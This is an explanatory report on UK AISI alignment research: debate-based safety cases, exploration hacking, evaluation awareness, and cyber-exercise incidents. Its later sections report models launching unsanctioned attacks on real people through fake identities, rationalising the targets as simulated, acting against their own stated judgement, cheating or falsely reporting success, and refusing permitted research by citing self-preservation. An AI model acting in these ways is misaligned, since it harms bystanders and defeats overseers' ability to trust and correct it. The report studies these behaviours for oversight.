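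The first papers give some support to AISI's reasoning. Computer scientists have spent decades studying how to check the work of an untrusted computer, and economists have long studied people who hide what they can do. Both groups produced results on AI within eight months of the grants' announcement. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who advises the fund, says on UK AISI's website that much research is still needed to make the aims of alignment concrete. These papers do state exactly what a check would establish and when it would fail.

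The result that a regulator could use soonest came from an experiment by AI safety researchers, which showed a method failing. The theoretical guarantees hold only under certain conditions, and nobody yet knows whether commercial models meet them. None of the 13 projects sets out to test this for the proofs about rewinding or incentives. AISI could commission such work fairly cheaply, since the theorists have already specified what to measure.

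## Could a safety case turn alignment research into evidence a regulator can judge?

A proof about rewinding a model and an experiment on invented shipping rules are hard to combine, and neither is enough for an official to judge whether a particular system is safe to use. A safety case links each piece of evidence to a specific claim. Its writers start with the claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use, then split it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. An inspector can then see which claims lack evidence.

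AISI's researchers have published several safety case "sketches", which set out the argument a developer might one day make about an imagined system, including evidence that nobody has yet. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument: that a model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, that it would not cause the harm although it could, and that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. AISI staff helped write sketches of inability and safeguard arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) is the first detailed sketch arguing that a capable model would not cause harm, which makes it a case about alignment. It became the basis for the alignment part of AISI's research agenda shortly before the Alignment Project opened, so its gaps help explain what the fund pays for.

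### A researcher in a sealed data centre

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI agent, slightly better than human experts, that does research for the company that built it. They consider the danger of sabotage, where the agent fakes results so that the company misjudges, say, the safety of its next model. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, it runs for about 12 hours, and it returns something like a research paper that would have taken people one or two weeks. The developers then reset the data centre. A second copy of the model advises staff but cannot run code, and it needs a similar safety argument of its own.

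In this safety case, an answer counts as honest if it is correct. Even an innocent mistake therefore counts as dishonest, but nobody has to find out what the model believes. The case's four claims are that the model has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

### How debate helps a weaker judge

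In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate, a training method that rewards whichever of two AI systems convinces a less capable judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a company's software. One system writes the code and the other, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes the step where the code calls a library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. A person can quickly check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the code.

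If debate works, lying is a losing strategy, because an honest opponent can lead the judge to the lie. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) offers a proof that, in principle, the judge has to inspect very little of the transcript.

### Has the model become good at debate?

The claim is that training has brought both debaters to an equilibrium, where neither could win more by changing its strategy. Buhl and colleagues want a proof that debaters of realistic size can play this well, and records showing that more training no longer raises their rewards. Such records wouldn't prove that the debaters have reached an equilibrium, because rewards also level off when training gets stuck.

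The model itself might be the reason. This kind of training reinforces the moves that earn reward, but it cannot reinforce a move the model never tries. For example, a critic might avoid a powerful counterargument that it did not want people to learn about, and its rewards would then level off below what it could earn. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

The case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model is not passing up much reward. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's rewards hold up, it was probably already playing well. Another is to take the best of many attempts by a trusted model as a rough estimate of how much reward a search should find. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not know how to get a robust guarantee, which they called a major gap, and they strongly expected it to require new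 ways of looking inside models. They also thought exploration hacking was the main danger at this step, but they described this view as "mostly a hunch" and left the space for evidence blank.

The approach still has an advantage over looking for a model's secret motives, which are hard even to define. Reward is a number, so researchers at least know what they are trying to measure.

### Does winning mean being right?

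Buhl and colleagues compare a debate to a game of Go. One game between strong players follows a single path through the possible moves, yet its result is evidence about which moves were best. Similarly, one debate should give the result that judges would reach if they heard every possible argument and counterargument. Judges could not hear them all in practice, so the safety case needs a proof that debate imitates this exhaustive process, and reasons to think the process would reach the truth.

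A debater can defeat the method with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no published method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can say that the number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. The honest opponent knows that the argument has a flaw but not where, so it can only challenge a range at random and will probably pick one where the claim is true.

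The proposed solution gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover breaks a question into smaller claims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then receives reward for picking a claim where the estimate is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low. If one of a hundred claims contains the flaw, the estimator can give each a 1 per cent chance of being false. The prover can't locate the flaw either, so it receives almost no reward.

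The method rejects even a true argument if it depends on too few details. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the argument is stable. If only 50 of 99 studies find that it works, a single mistake could overturn the result, so the method rejects the argument. Rejecting unstable arguments keeps the method safe but makes it less useful, and Buhl and colleagues had no evidence on how many questions in AI research have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, because one false step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check proofs instead.

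They prove that debaters near equilibrium answer more than 1 − 5*ε* of questions correctly. The proof requires that the AI can answer every smaller claim and that the argument is stable, and each condition may fail on at most a fraction *ε*/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ of questions. Here *d* is the number of times the debaters break a claim down, and *ρ* measures how sensitive each step is to errors. The two-thirds majority has a *ρ* of 4. If *d* is 3 and the target is 1 per cent wrong answers, each condition can fail on only about eight questions in a million.

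*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that applies to each question separately, so a few unsuitable questions no longer weaken it for the rest. A debater with a wrong answer loses each debate with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ, whatever it does, while an honest debater with a stable argument can always win. In the same example, that minimum is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates reduce the chance of missing a wrong answer to 5 per cent or less. The judge answers one question per debate, or about 190 in total, whereas an exhaustive check would take nearly a million if every step splits a claim into 99. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking the judge questions.

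These figures assume that the judge is always right. If the judge made a random mistake in 1 debate out of 100, an honest debater would have about an 85 per cent chance of losing at least one of the 190 debates.

### How good are the judges?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar scientific topics. By design, about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Judges picked the correct one of two statements 41 per cent of the time before the debate and 58 per cent afterwards, while guessing would have scored 50. Listening to a single AI adviser argue for one answer did not help. The method in the safety case might do better, because these debates were short and judges had to settle the whole question instead of one narrow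 point.

Training would take more judgements than people could supply, so Buhl and colleagues plan to use a model that imitates human judges. When Carro and colleagues tested AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall may have been due to chance.

A judge's random mistakes tend to cancel out over a long training run, but its biases do not, and debaters can learn to exploit them. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which debate training reduced cheating compared with a standard method, and another in which debaters improved at mathematics but also learned to exploit the AI judge. The problem may get worse as the gap in ability between judge and debater widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but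 every method worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

The form of the argument can also mislead a careful judge. A debater could use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the last step would not notice. Buhl and colleagues also worry that some truths do not fit the format. An experienced researcher may correctly judge that an experiment is not worth running but be unable to break the reasons into steps.

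### What an asymptotic guarantee proves

The debate case aims for an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method will bring unsafe behaviour below a chosen level, given enough data and training and provided that stated assumptions hold. The proof would not show whether a particular model has reached that level, and it would not apply if one of the assumptions were false.

Resolution, the non-profit where Irving and Jacob Pfau now work, says that such guarantees exist for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks, the technology behind all current leading models. It hopes to prove guarantees under certain assumptions about training and then make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible, rather than prove a guarantee for neural networks themselves. It accepts that debate is useless if the safe equilibrium exists but practical training can't reach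 it.

Most debate theory covers which problems a judge could settle with the help of debaters who already play well, not whether training would produce such debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning instead. When Buhl and colleagues looked for evidence that training could find the equilibrium in a reasonable time, the best evidence they could cite was a result about games simple enough to write out as a table.

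A conditional proof is still useful to an inspector because it turns a vague worry about whether training works into a list of assumptions that people can test one by one. Buhl and colleagues would combine it with behavioural tests and studies of the model's internals, so that one mistaken assumption would not invalidate the whole case.

### Does the model stay honest in use?

A model that debated honestly in training might change once it started work. The proposed answer is to keep training the model while it works. Debaters argue over every answer and action, and developers update the model at regular intervals using the same rewards as in the original training. A model that can recognise tests gains little by doing so, because its real work is tested too. Before anyone uses the final paper, another version of the model checks it in several debates, and the developers discard the paper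 if it fails any.

The evidence for this claim would be fairly ordinary. The developer would show that updates are frequent enough, that they reach every copy of the model and that the agent cannot switch them off. But an update comes after the mistake that prompted it, so Buhl and colleagues limit the case to low-stakes settings, in which the agent cannot do much damage before the next update.

### What a 1 per cent error rate would mean

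The same error rate can be harmless or disastrous, depending on the number of steps and how many mistakes it takes to cause harm. Suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that 100 steps are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so a project that fails if any step is wrong would fail more often than not. If serious harm takes at least five wrong steps, its chance is only about 0.3 per cent over 100 steps, but about 97 per cent over 1,000.

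Errors may not be independent either. An agent that is right throughout 99 runs and wrong throughout the hundredth also has an average error rate of 1 per cent. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible. They would ask experts how many bad actions successful sabotage requires, then calculate whether the agent could take that many in one run. Resetting the data centre should stop the agent from spreading a plan over several runs. An average error rate is poor evidence about a run in which the agent's errors are concentrated, so the safety case would depend heavily on the debates about the final paper.

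Sabotage might not require a false statement. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can steer the judge by how it frames true evidence. Buhl and colleagues recognise that an agent could similarly include misleading but technically true claims in a paper, and they concede that debates about whether the paper is true might miss them. They also list malicious code and escape from the data centre as dangers, but work out the argument only for sabotage.

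Companies already let other agents do far more than this one is allowed to do. The agents that misbehaved in AISI's August 2026 tests had access to the open internet, where a single action can cause harm that later training cannot undo. Buhl and colleagues accept that their low-stakes claim will probably not hold for the most dangerous systems. They hope developers can use early systems, under these restrictions, to do the alignment research that later systems will need.

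### Would an aircraft engineer accept it?

Feakins and colleagues, the York researchers who complained that AI safety cases lack discipline, included the debate sketch in their review. They mainly object that AI researchers write safety cases to justify a system they have already built. Engineers test aircraft, but they trust an aircraft because of decisions they made from the first design onwards. A proper case begins with the design, continues until the system is retired, and changes what the builders do.

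A safety case produced too late can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone wants to believe. Feakins and colleagues take this idea from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who wrote it had missed the risk of the fire that destroyed the plane.

This objection is more damaging to a case that rests on tests of a finished model than to the debate sketch, which is mostly about how to train the agent and design the place where it works. But the sketch starts from a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, and does not cover what that model picked up or whether the company is careful. Feakins and colleagues find the same weakness in AISI's general paper on safety cases, by Benjamin Hilton and others. They say it explores development little and implies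 that arguments from a company's safety culture suit only less capable systems, whereas they argue that a careful organisation matters more as systems become more capable. Hilton and his co-authors do include among their open problems how far current training encourages deception, so AISI accepts that development matters, even if it has not yet worked out what a safety case should include about it.

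Feakins and colleagues also note that none of the work they cite on AI safety cases had been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves so quickly. Conferences have reviewed some of the research on debate, but not the safety case that relies on it. The debate proof needed checking because the first version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, which came from the definition of stability, and fixed it. A regulator could guard against such errors by requiring computer-checked proofs, though these would not show that the assumptions hold for a real model.

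### Who would write the case?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues against safety cases in *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*. He thinks people who set out to show that a model is safe will gather evidence badly. He says a company would probably carry on even if it could not make a good case, so its staff would be under pressure to make a weak case look convincing. He would rather have companies publish risk reports that set out the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents and interviews with employees. Independent experts would review the full report and say whether the company had removed anything important from the public version.

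Greenblatt considers the objection that if developers do not have to prove safety, a lack of evidence of danger counts in their favour, which gives them a strong reason not to look for it. He agrees that the burden should be on developers. But he doubts that "they failed to show it is safe" would be enough to make anyone act, and he expects that requiring proof of safety would produce mostly bad safety cases.

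AISI's sketch has few of the faults he describes. Buhl and colleagues mark the objections that could defeat each claim, leave blanks where they have no evidence, and conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They set out five areas of open problems: better debate protocols, practical experiments, exploration hacking, high-stakes settings, and how far honest answers lead to aligned actions. Writing the case helped them see what was missing. But AISI had no model to sell, so their candour is little evidence of what a company would write.

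A regulator with the power to refuse would both weaken and strengthen Greenblatt's argument. Companies would have to take safety cases seriously because a failed case would have consequences, but they would also have more to gain from hiding bad news. Greenblatt suggests that a company could include a safety case in its risk report for outsiders to criticise. The developer would still bear the burden of proof, and the criticism would give the regulator evidence the developer had not selected to support its own conclusion.

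### When AI systems write the safety research

The imagined agent might do alignment research, and its work could become evidence in the next model's safety case. A year after the debate sketch, three of its four authors helped to write a warning about this. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe, while people do less and less of the work. It argues that the resulting case for safety could be convincing but wrong, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

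Much alignment research depends on judgements that people are bad at checking. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers test something else and judge how much the results reveal about the real danger. In most sciences, later experiments expose errors in such judgements, but alignment researchers might not discover an error until a misaligned system has been released.

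People make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why they would be harder to find in an AI agent's work. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make strange mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for, such as naming a test file so that the model can tell it is being tested. They can produce more papers than anyone can read carefully. Some of their arguments may be too hard for people to follow. Copies of the same model are also likely to share the same blind spots.

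Evidence from several studies is hard to combine when they share the same weaknesses. Suppose three studies find a model safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 1 in 1,000. If the 10 per cent comes from one assumption they all share, the chance is 1 in 10, and more studies based on that assumption would not reduce it.

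The debate case does not protect against this. It limits the number of wrong answers, but here the conclusion could be wrong even if every study reported its result and its uncertainty correctly. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing debate methods combine smaller claims by simple logic and have no satisfactory way to combine probabilities that depend on one another. Some of the smaller claims would also be hard to judge on their own, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.

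Their argument is mostly theoretical, though they cite company tests from spring 2026 in which models faced impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 per cent of the time. People caught these failures, so the tests show that agents produce bad work but not that it gets past reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This test would be worth running before any regulator accepted safety research written by AI systems.

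### Five questions for the debate case

The debate case makes a more definite claim than companies usually do. It specifies the use, the setting and the harm, and a developer would have to supply figures for how often the agent is wrong and how many wrong actions it would take to do damage. So far, both figures are variables in a formula, with no values assigned.

Nobody knows the error rate of the safety case as a whole. The theorems limit how often a wrong answer survives debate if the judge is reliable and the debaters play well, but not how often an inspector would pass a model that had held back in training or learned to exploit its judge. Researchers could begin to measure this by deliberately training some models to do each of these things and counting how many passed inspection.

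Outsiders can check the proofs, and could rerun debates if the company gave them the models. They could not repeat the training without the data and computing power, though a training record might partly make up for this. In the prover-estimator method, a prover that gives honest, stable arguments can earn an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, or about 0.004 in the example above, and a prover that often lies should earn less. An inspector could compare the average reward in the company's record with that threshold, but the comparison would be weak evidence if the estimator had been playing badly.

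The safety case is better than an ordinary evaluation at handling models that behave differently when tested, because it does not distinguish between testing and use. A model could still hold back throughout training, and continuing the training would not reveal this, so the case depends on the exploration guarantee to rule it out.

No one has set a pass mark either. British safety regulation generally requires operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", weighing the cost of further precautions against the benefit. Feakins and colleagues think this principle would help with AI, where even a tiny chance of existential catastrophe can otherwise seem infinitely bad. But a public body would still have to decide how many wrong answers are acceptable in each setting. That body could use the safety case to refuse a system long before it could use the case to approve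 one. A developer with no exploration guarantee would fail on the first claim, and nobody knew how to provide that guarantee when Buhl and colleagues wrote the case.

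## What can government tests of a model's alignment show today?

Government testers can run alignment evaluations to learn how a model behaves, even before a safety case is finished. The AI Security Institute described its first detailed alignment evaluation study in November 2025 and updated the method for newer models in April 2026. Three months later, it learned more about misbehaviour by accident while testing something else.

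### Chances to sabotage safety research

Souly and colleagues, who work at AISI, tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant at an AI company, with the job of changing or monitoring another model's behaviour. The assistant could quietly do the job badly, for example by recommending a weak monitor when the company wanted help choosing one for its chatbot.

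The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. They also varied whether the model under study was the assistant itself, in case it resisted changes to its own behaviour. They chose some research purposes to provoke a reaction, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves or report wrongdoing.

The company was imaginary. The test used Petri, a testing program that Anthropic had released publicly, to have a second AI model play the user and make up the output of the assistant's software tools. If the assistant refused to help or mentioned that it might be in a test, the second model could go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.

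An AI grader flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. The researchers read a sample of these and judged them all false alarms, mostly because the assistant had given a sensible reason for a choice that was not the best. They confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models.

However, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to take part. Their stated reasons included a model's right to preserve itself or to blow the whistle, objections to helping with their own training, and the need for people at the company to approve the change first. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to format some text for the study itself, on the grounds that the research involved deception.

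An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, because the company knows the work has not been done and can give it to someone else. But the model still has not done what the user wanted, and the tester learns little about whether it would have done the job honestly.

### Making a test look like work

Petri's standard version sometimes included suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake output, which could show the model that it was being tested. AISI's researchers therefore built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, after studying the traffic between it and Anthropic's servers.

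The researchers checked the simulation against records of AISI staff using Claude Code for their own work. A model summarised each record as a task, and the researchers ran those tasks through the simulation. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to come from a test. The best model, the Opus 4.5 preview, was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and most of the others did worse than chance.

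The same models could reliably tell the sabotage scenarios from real work, and often explained that the scenarios involved unusually sensitive, high-stakes decisions. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* therefore separates suspicion caused by the environment, which the imitation had mostly removed, from suspicion caused by the task. Better software can do little about suspicion caused by the task, because few people ask a programming assistant to alter its successor's values. If companies regularly gave models such tasks, the models would presumably be just as suspicious at work as in the test, and the test would again be a fair guide to how they act at work.

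The researchers also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test unprompted. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7 per cent of cases when it answered directly and 17.1 per cent when it reasoned first. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. These counts include passing mentions, and a model that mentioned a test often went on to treat the situation as real.

The newer model, the Opus 4.5 preview, mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but this does not show that it was easier to fool. When the researchers asked directly, it recognised tests as well as Sonnet 4.5 did, and 2 to 3 percentage points better in some settings. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI could not read its full reasoning, so the lack of mentions is very weak evidence about whether it recognised the tests.

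Souly and colleagues call their results initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage safety research. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would escape detection, or after a trigger they had not tried. They tested a limited set of scenarios and only one route to harm, leaving out others such as sabotaging a company's decisions. They also expect more capable models to recognise such tests more easily.

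### What 300 clean runs prove

If a model completes 300 test runs without misbehaving, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 1 per cent (the upper limit is roughly 3/*n* after *n* clean runs). In a product that handles a million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 10,000 failures daily.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Testers often reach 300 by running 100 scenarios three times each. If the model always makes the same choice in a given scenario, the repeats add no information, and 100 clean scenarios only show that the rate is below about 3 per cent. The right upper limit will usually lie between that figure and the one for 300 independent runs.

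It also assumes that the test runs resemble real use, and evaluation awareness breaks this assumption. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects signs of a test, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks otherwise. The table shows its chance of passing.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Failure rate in the test | Chance of 300 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | about 1 in 5 million |
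| 90% | 1% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 74% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

A model that recognises half its tests will almost certainly still fail, so moderate awareness barely weakens a test of this size. Awareness becomes a problem when the model recognises nearly all its tests. More runs help only if there are some tests the model doesn't recognise.

A tester could do the calculation with only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test, but this works only if models always say when they suspect one. The figures for unprompted mentions are therefore a poor substitute for those in the first column of the table, which the tester needs.

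### An accident in July 2026

AISI's clearest evidence of misbehaviour came from the cyber security exercise in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, did so in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their combined 44.

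In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project run by people outside the exercise and used fake identities to press for its approval, which a human maintainer refused. The AI Security Institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. These runs were also not independent of each other, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

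UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes alignment as including respect for the limits a model has been given. Mythos 5 had two possible defences by that standard. The first is that AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and an error in the instructions sometimes led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. The second is that Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe this, it made a factual mistake and may not have been willing to harm anyone.

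The instructions explain only part of the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI's researchers then ran further experiments on both defences.

### Saying one thing and doing another

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. When an agent works on a long task, its software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from shortly before the attack and corrected wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They tested each version both by letting the model carry on with the task and by stopping it to ask about the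 maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. When the researchers let it continue instead of asking, it went on with the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. Adding a section that explicitly prohibited attacks reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people; Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and little or none in the others.

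A model in the experiment on invented shipping rules likewise endorsed its charter in conversation but broke it while working on tasks, which gives a regulator a second reason not to rely on what a model says about its values. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this because they lacked details of the training.

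The second defence was also weak. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models made about the maintainer, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although it had been in use since June of that year. It also argued that the stranger must be part of the exercise, because a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger. This assumes that the organisers intended the attack.

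As the attack went on, Mythos 5's output described the maintainer as simulated more and more often, but in 18 of 25 runs an AI grader judged the new information to be evidence that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that rewarding models for finishing tasks during training may encourage it. The evidence for that cause is indirect, and much of the analysis relies on the models' written reasoning, which nobody can fully verify.

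If they are right, such reasoning could also defeat the monitors that companies use to watch their agents, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept a false excuse in it. Anthropic reached that conclusion about its own monitor after studying one of four incidents in its cyber evaluations. Anthropic had told Claude that those exercises were simulations without internet access, so the false belief at least had some basis there.

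### Eight models, 100 scenarios

A single incident might have been a fluke, so Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cyber security challenges and tried them on eight models. Each challenge had a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver an attack on somebody else. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the models had stopped in the other runs.

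| Model | Runs | Attempted an unsanctioned attack | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | outside the task or harmful |
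| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of working memory before the end of 153 of its 200 runs. The two models at the bottom of the ranking never attempted an attack, but neither result is good evidence of alignment.

GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks on people outside the challenge. When it stopped, it did so mainly because it had met or expected practical difficulties. By the calculation above, 500 clean runs put its rate of attempted attacks below 0.6 per cent if the runs are independent, but only where attacks are about as difficult as they were in this test. The result is closer to an argument that the model is unable to carry out attacks than to evidence of good intentions. OpenAI's later and more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attempted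 attacks in 7 and 32 per cent of runs respectively.

Opus 5.5 has the better record of the two. It did not even develop an attack, and its reasoning usually gave the right grounds for stopping. But the newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as an alignment test 45 per cent of the time, and the newer models did so more often.

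Anthropic may have improved its training, or its models may have become better at recognizing when they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the training. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. The ELLIS Institute's planned tools for studying test awareness might help settle the question.

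### When a model thinks nothing is real

GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent, by contrast, could be an overestimate. The model correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its software tools were returning invented results. A model may behave worse in a scenario it has identified as simulated, where nobody can be hurt, than it would in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main results on the recreated incident because it flagged a possible simulation so often.

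A tester can therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's alignment. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects that someone is judging its character, and worse if it suspects that its surroundings are fake. Both suspicions can occur in the same run, and nobody yet has a reliable way to correct for them.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation. Such descriptions are sometimes false, as Mythos 5's was in July. OpenAI found signs of the same suspicion in 0.76 per cent of its internal model use. A model that behaves well only when it treats its situation as real will sometimes mistake a real situation for a simulation and do harm.

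GPT-6 Astra also went beyond its instructions, regardless of what it believed about its surroundings. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), an AISI study, made the limits explicit in the ten scenarios where the model had misbehaved most. Attacks became much rarer but did not stop, and the model sometimes attacked a target it had classified as off limits. It often asked the operator for permission, then sometimes went ahead after receiving only replies it had recognised as automated.

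### How the tests do on the five questions

These tests can show how often a model behaved in a particular way in a particular setting. For example, Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned attack in 60 per cent of 500 runs across 100 simulated challenges. A regulator would care about behaviour in real use, and the researchers are careful not to make claims about that. They offer no evidence on whether attempts like these extend beyond cyber security challenges, and the sabotage study covers only research assistants.

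Nobody knows how often these tests would pass a misaligned model. Souly and colleagues found it hard to tune their AI grader because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune it on. Models deliberately trained to sabotage research could provide such cases, and would at least show whether the grader misses sabotage that was planted.

Outsiders could repeat part of the work. The original Petri is public, but AISI used its own modified version, had the companies' misuse filters switched off for the cyber tests, and read the models' full reasoning. Few other people have such access. However, Anthropic also carried out its own analysis of the incident, and both sets of investigators found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested.

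AISI was also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, but METR's findings were not yet public when AISI published its investigation. How far a regulator can rely on such a review depends partly on its terms. In a separate METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

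The tests are weakest on the fourth question, whether a method still works if the model behaves differently when tested. AISI showed that it could disguise the environment, but not the task, from the models of late 2025. A year later, it could not interpret either its best result, from Opus 5.5, or one of its worst, from GPT-6 Astra, because the models suspected they were being tested. Reading a model's reasoning helped the researchers notice the problem but did not solve it.

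There is no pass mark either, and the 100 scenarios show how hard it would be to choose one. The simplest rule would fail any model that attempted a single attack. Under that rule, Mythos 5.1 would fail because of one run in 300 and GPT-5.5 would pass, even though Mythos 5.1 usually stopped because an attack was wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 usually stopped because an attack looked difficult. A developer could also meet the rule by making its models better at recognising tests, so a regulator who adopted it might reward the skill that makes the tests unreliable.

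## Do the institutes mainly produce capability evaluations?

AISI published at least 49 blog posts in the twelve months to 5 December 2026. Thirteen reported capability evaluations and nine reported alignment evaluations. Capability work is therefore the largest part of the research AISI announces, but only about half of it.

### How 49 posts divide

The count takes each post on AISI's blog and sorts it by the main question in its title and one-line summary.

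| Kind of post | What it asks | Posts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | What can models do? | 13 | GPT-5.5's cyber skills |
| Safeguard testing | Does a defence hold? | 5 | an automated way to defeat models' safety filters |
| Alignment evaluation | What do models tend to do when they could misbehave, and how can testers detect it? | 9 | whether models would sabotage safety research |
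| Alignment theory | How could people align or oversee models? (no new test) | 1 | whether oversight will become harder |
| Other | anything else | 21 | partnerships, software tools, grant announcements |

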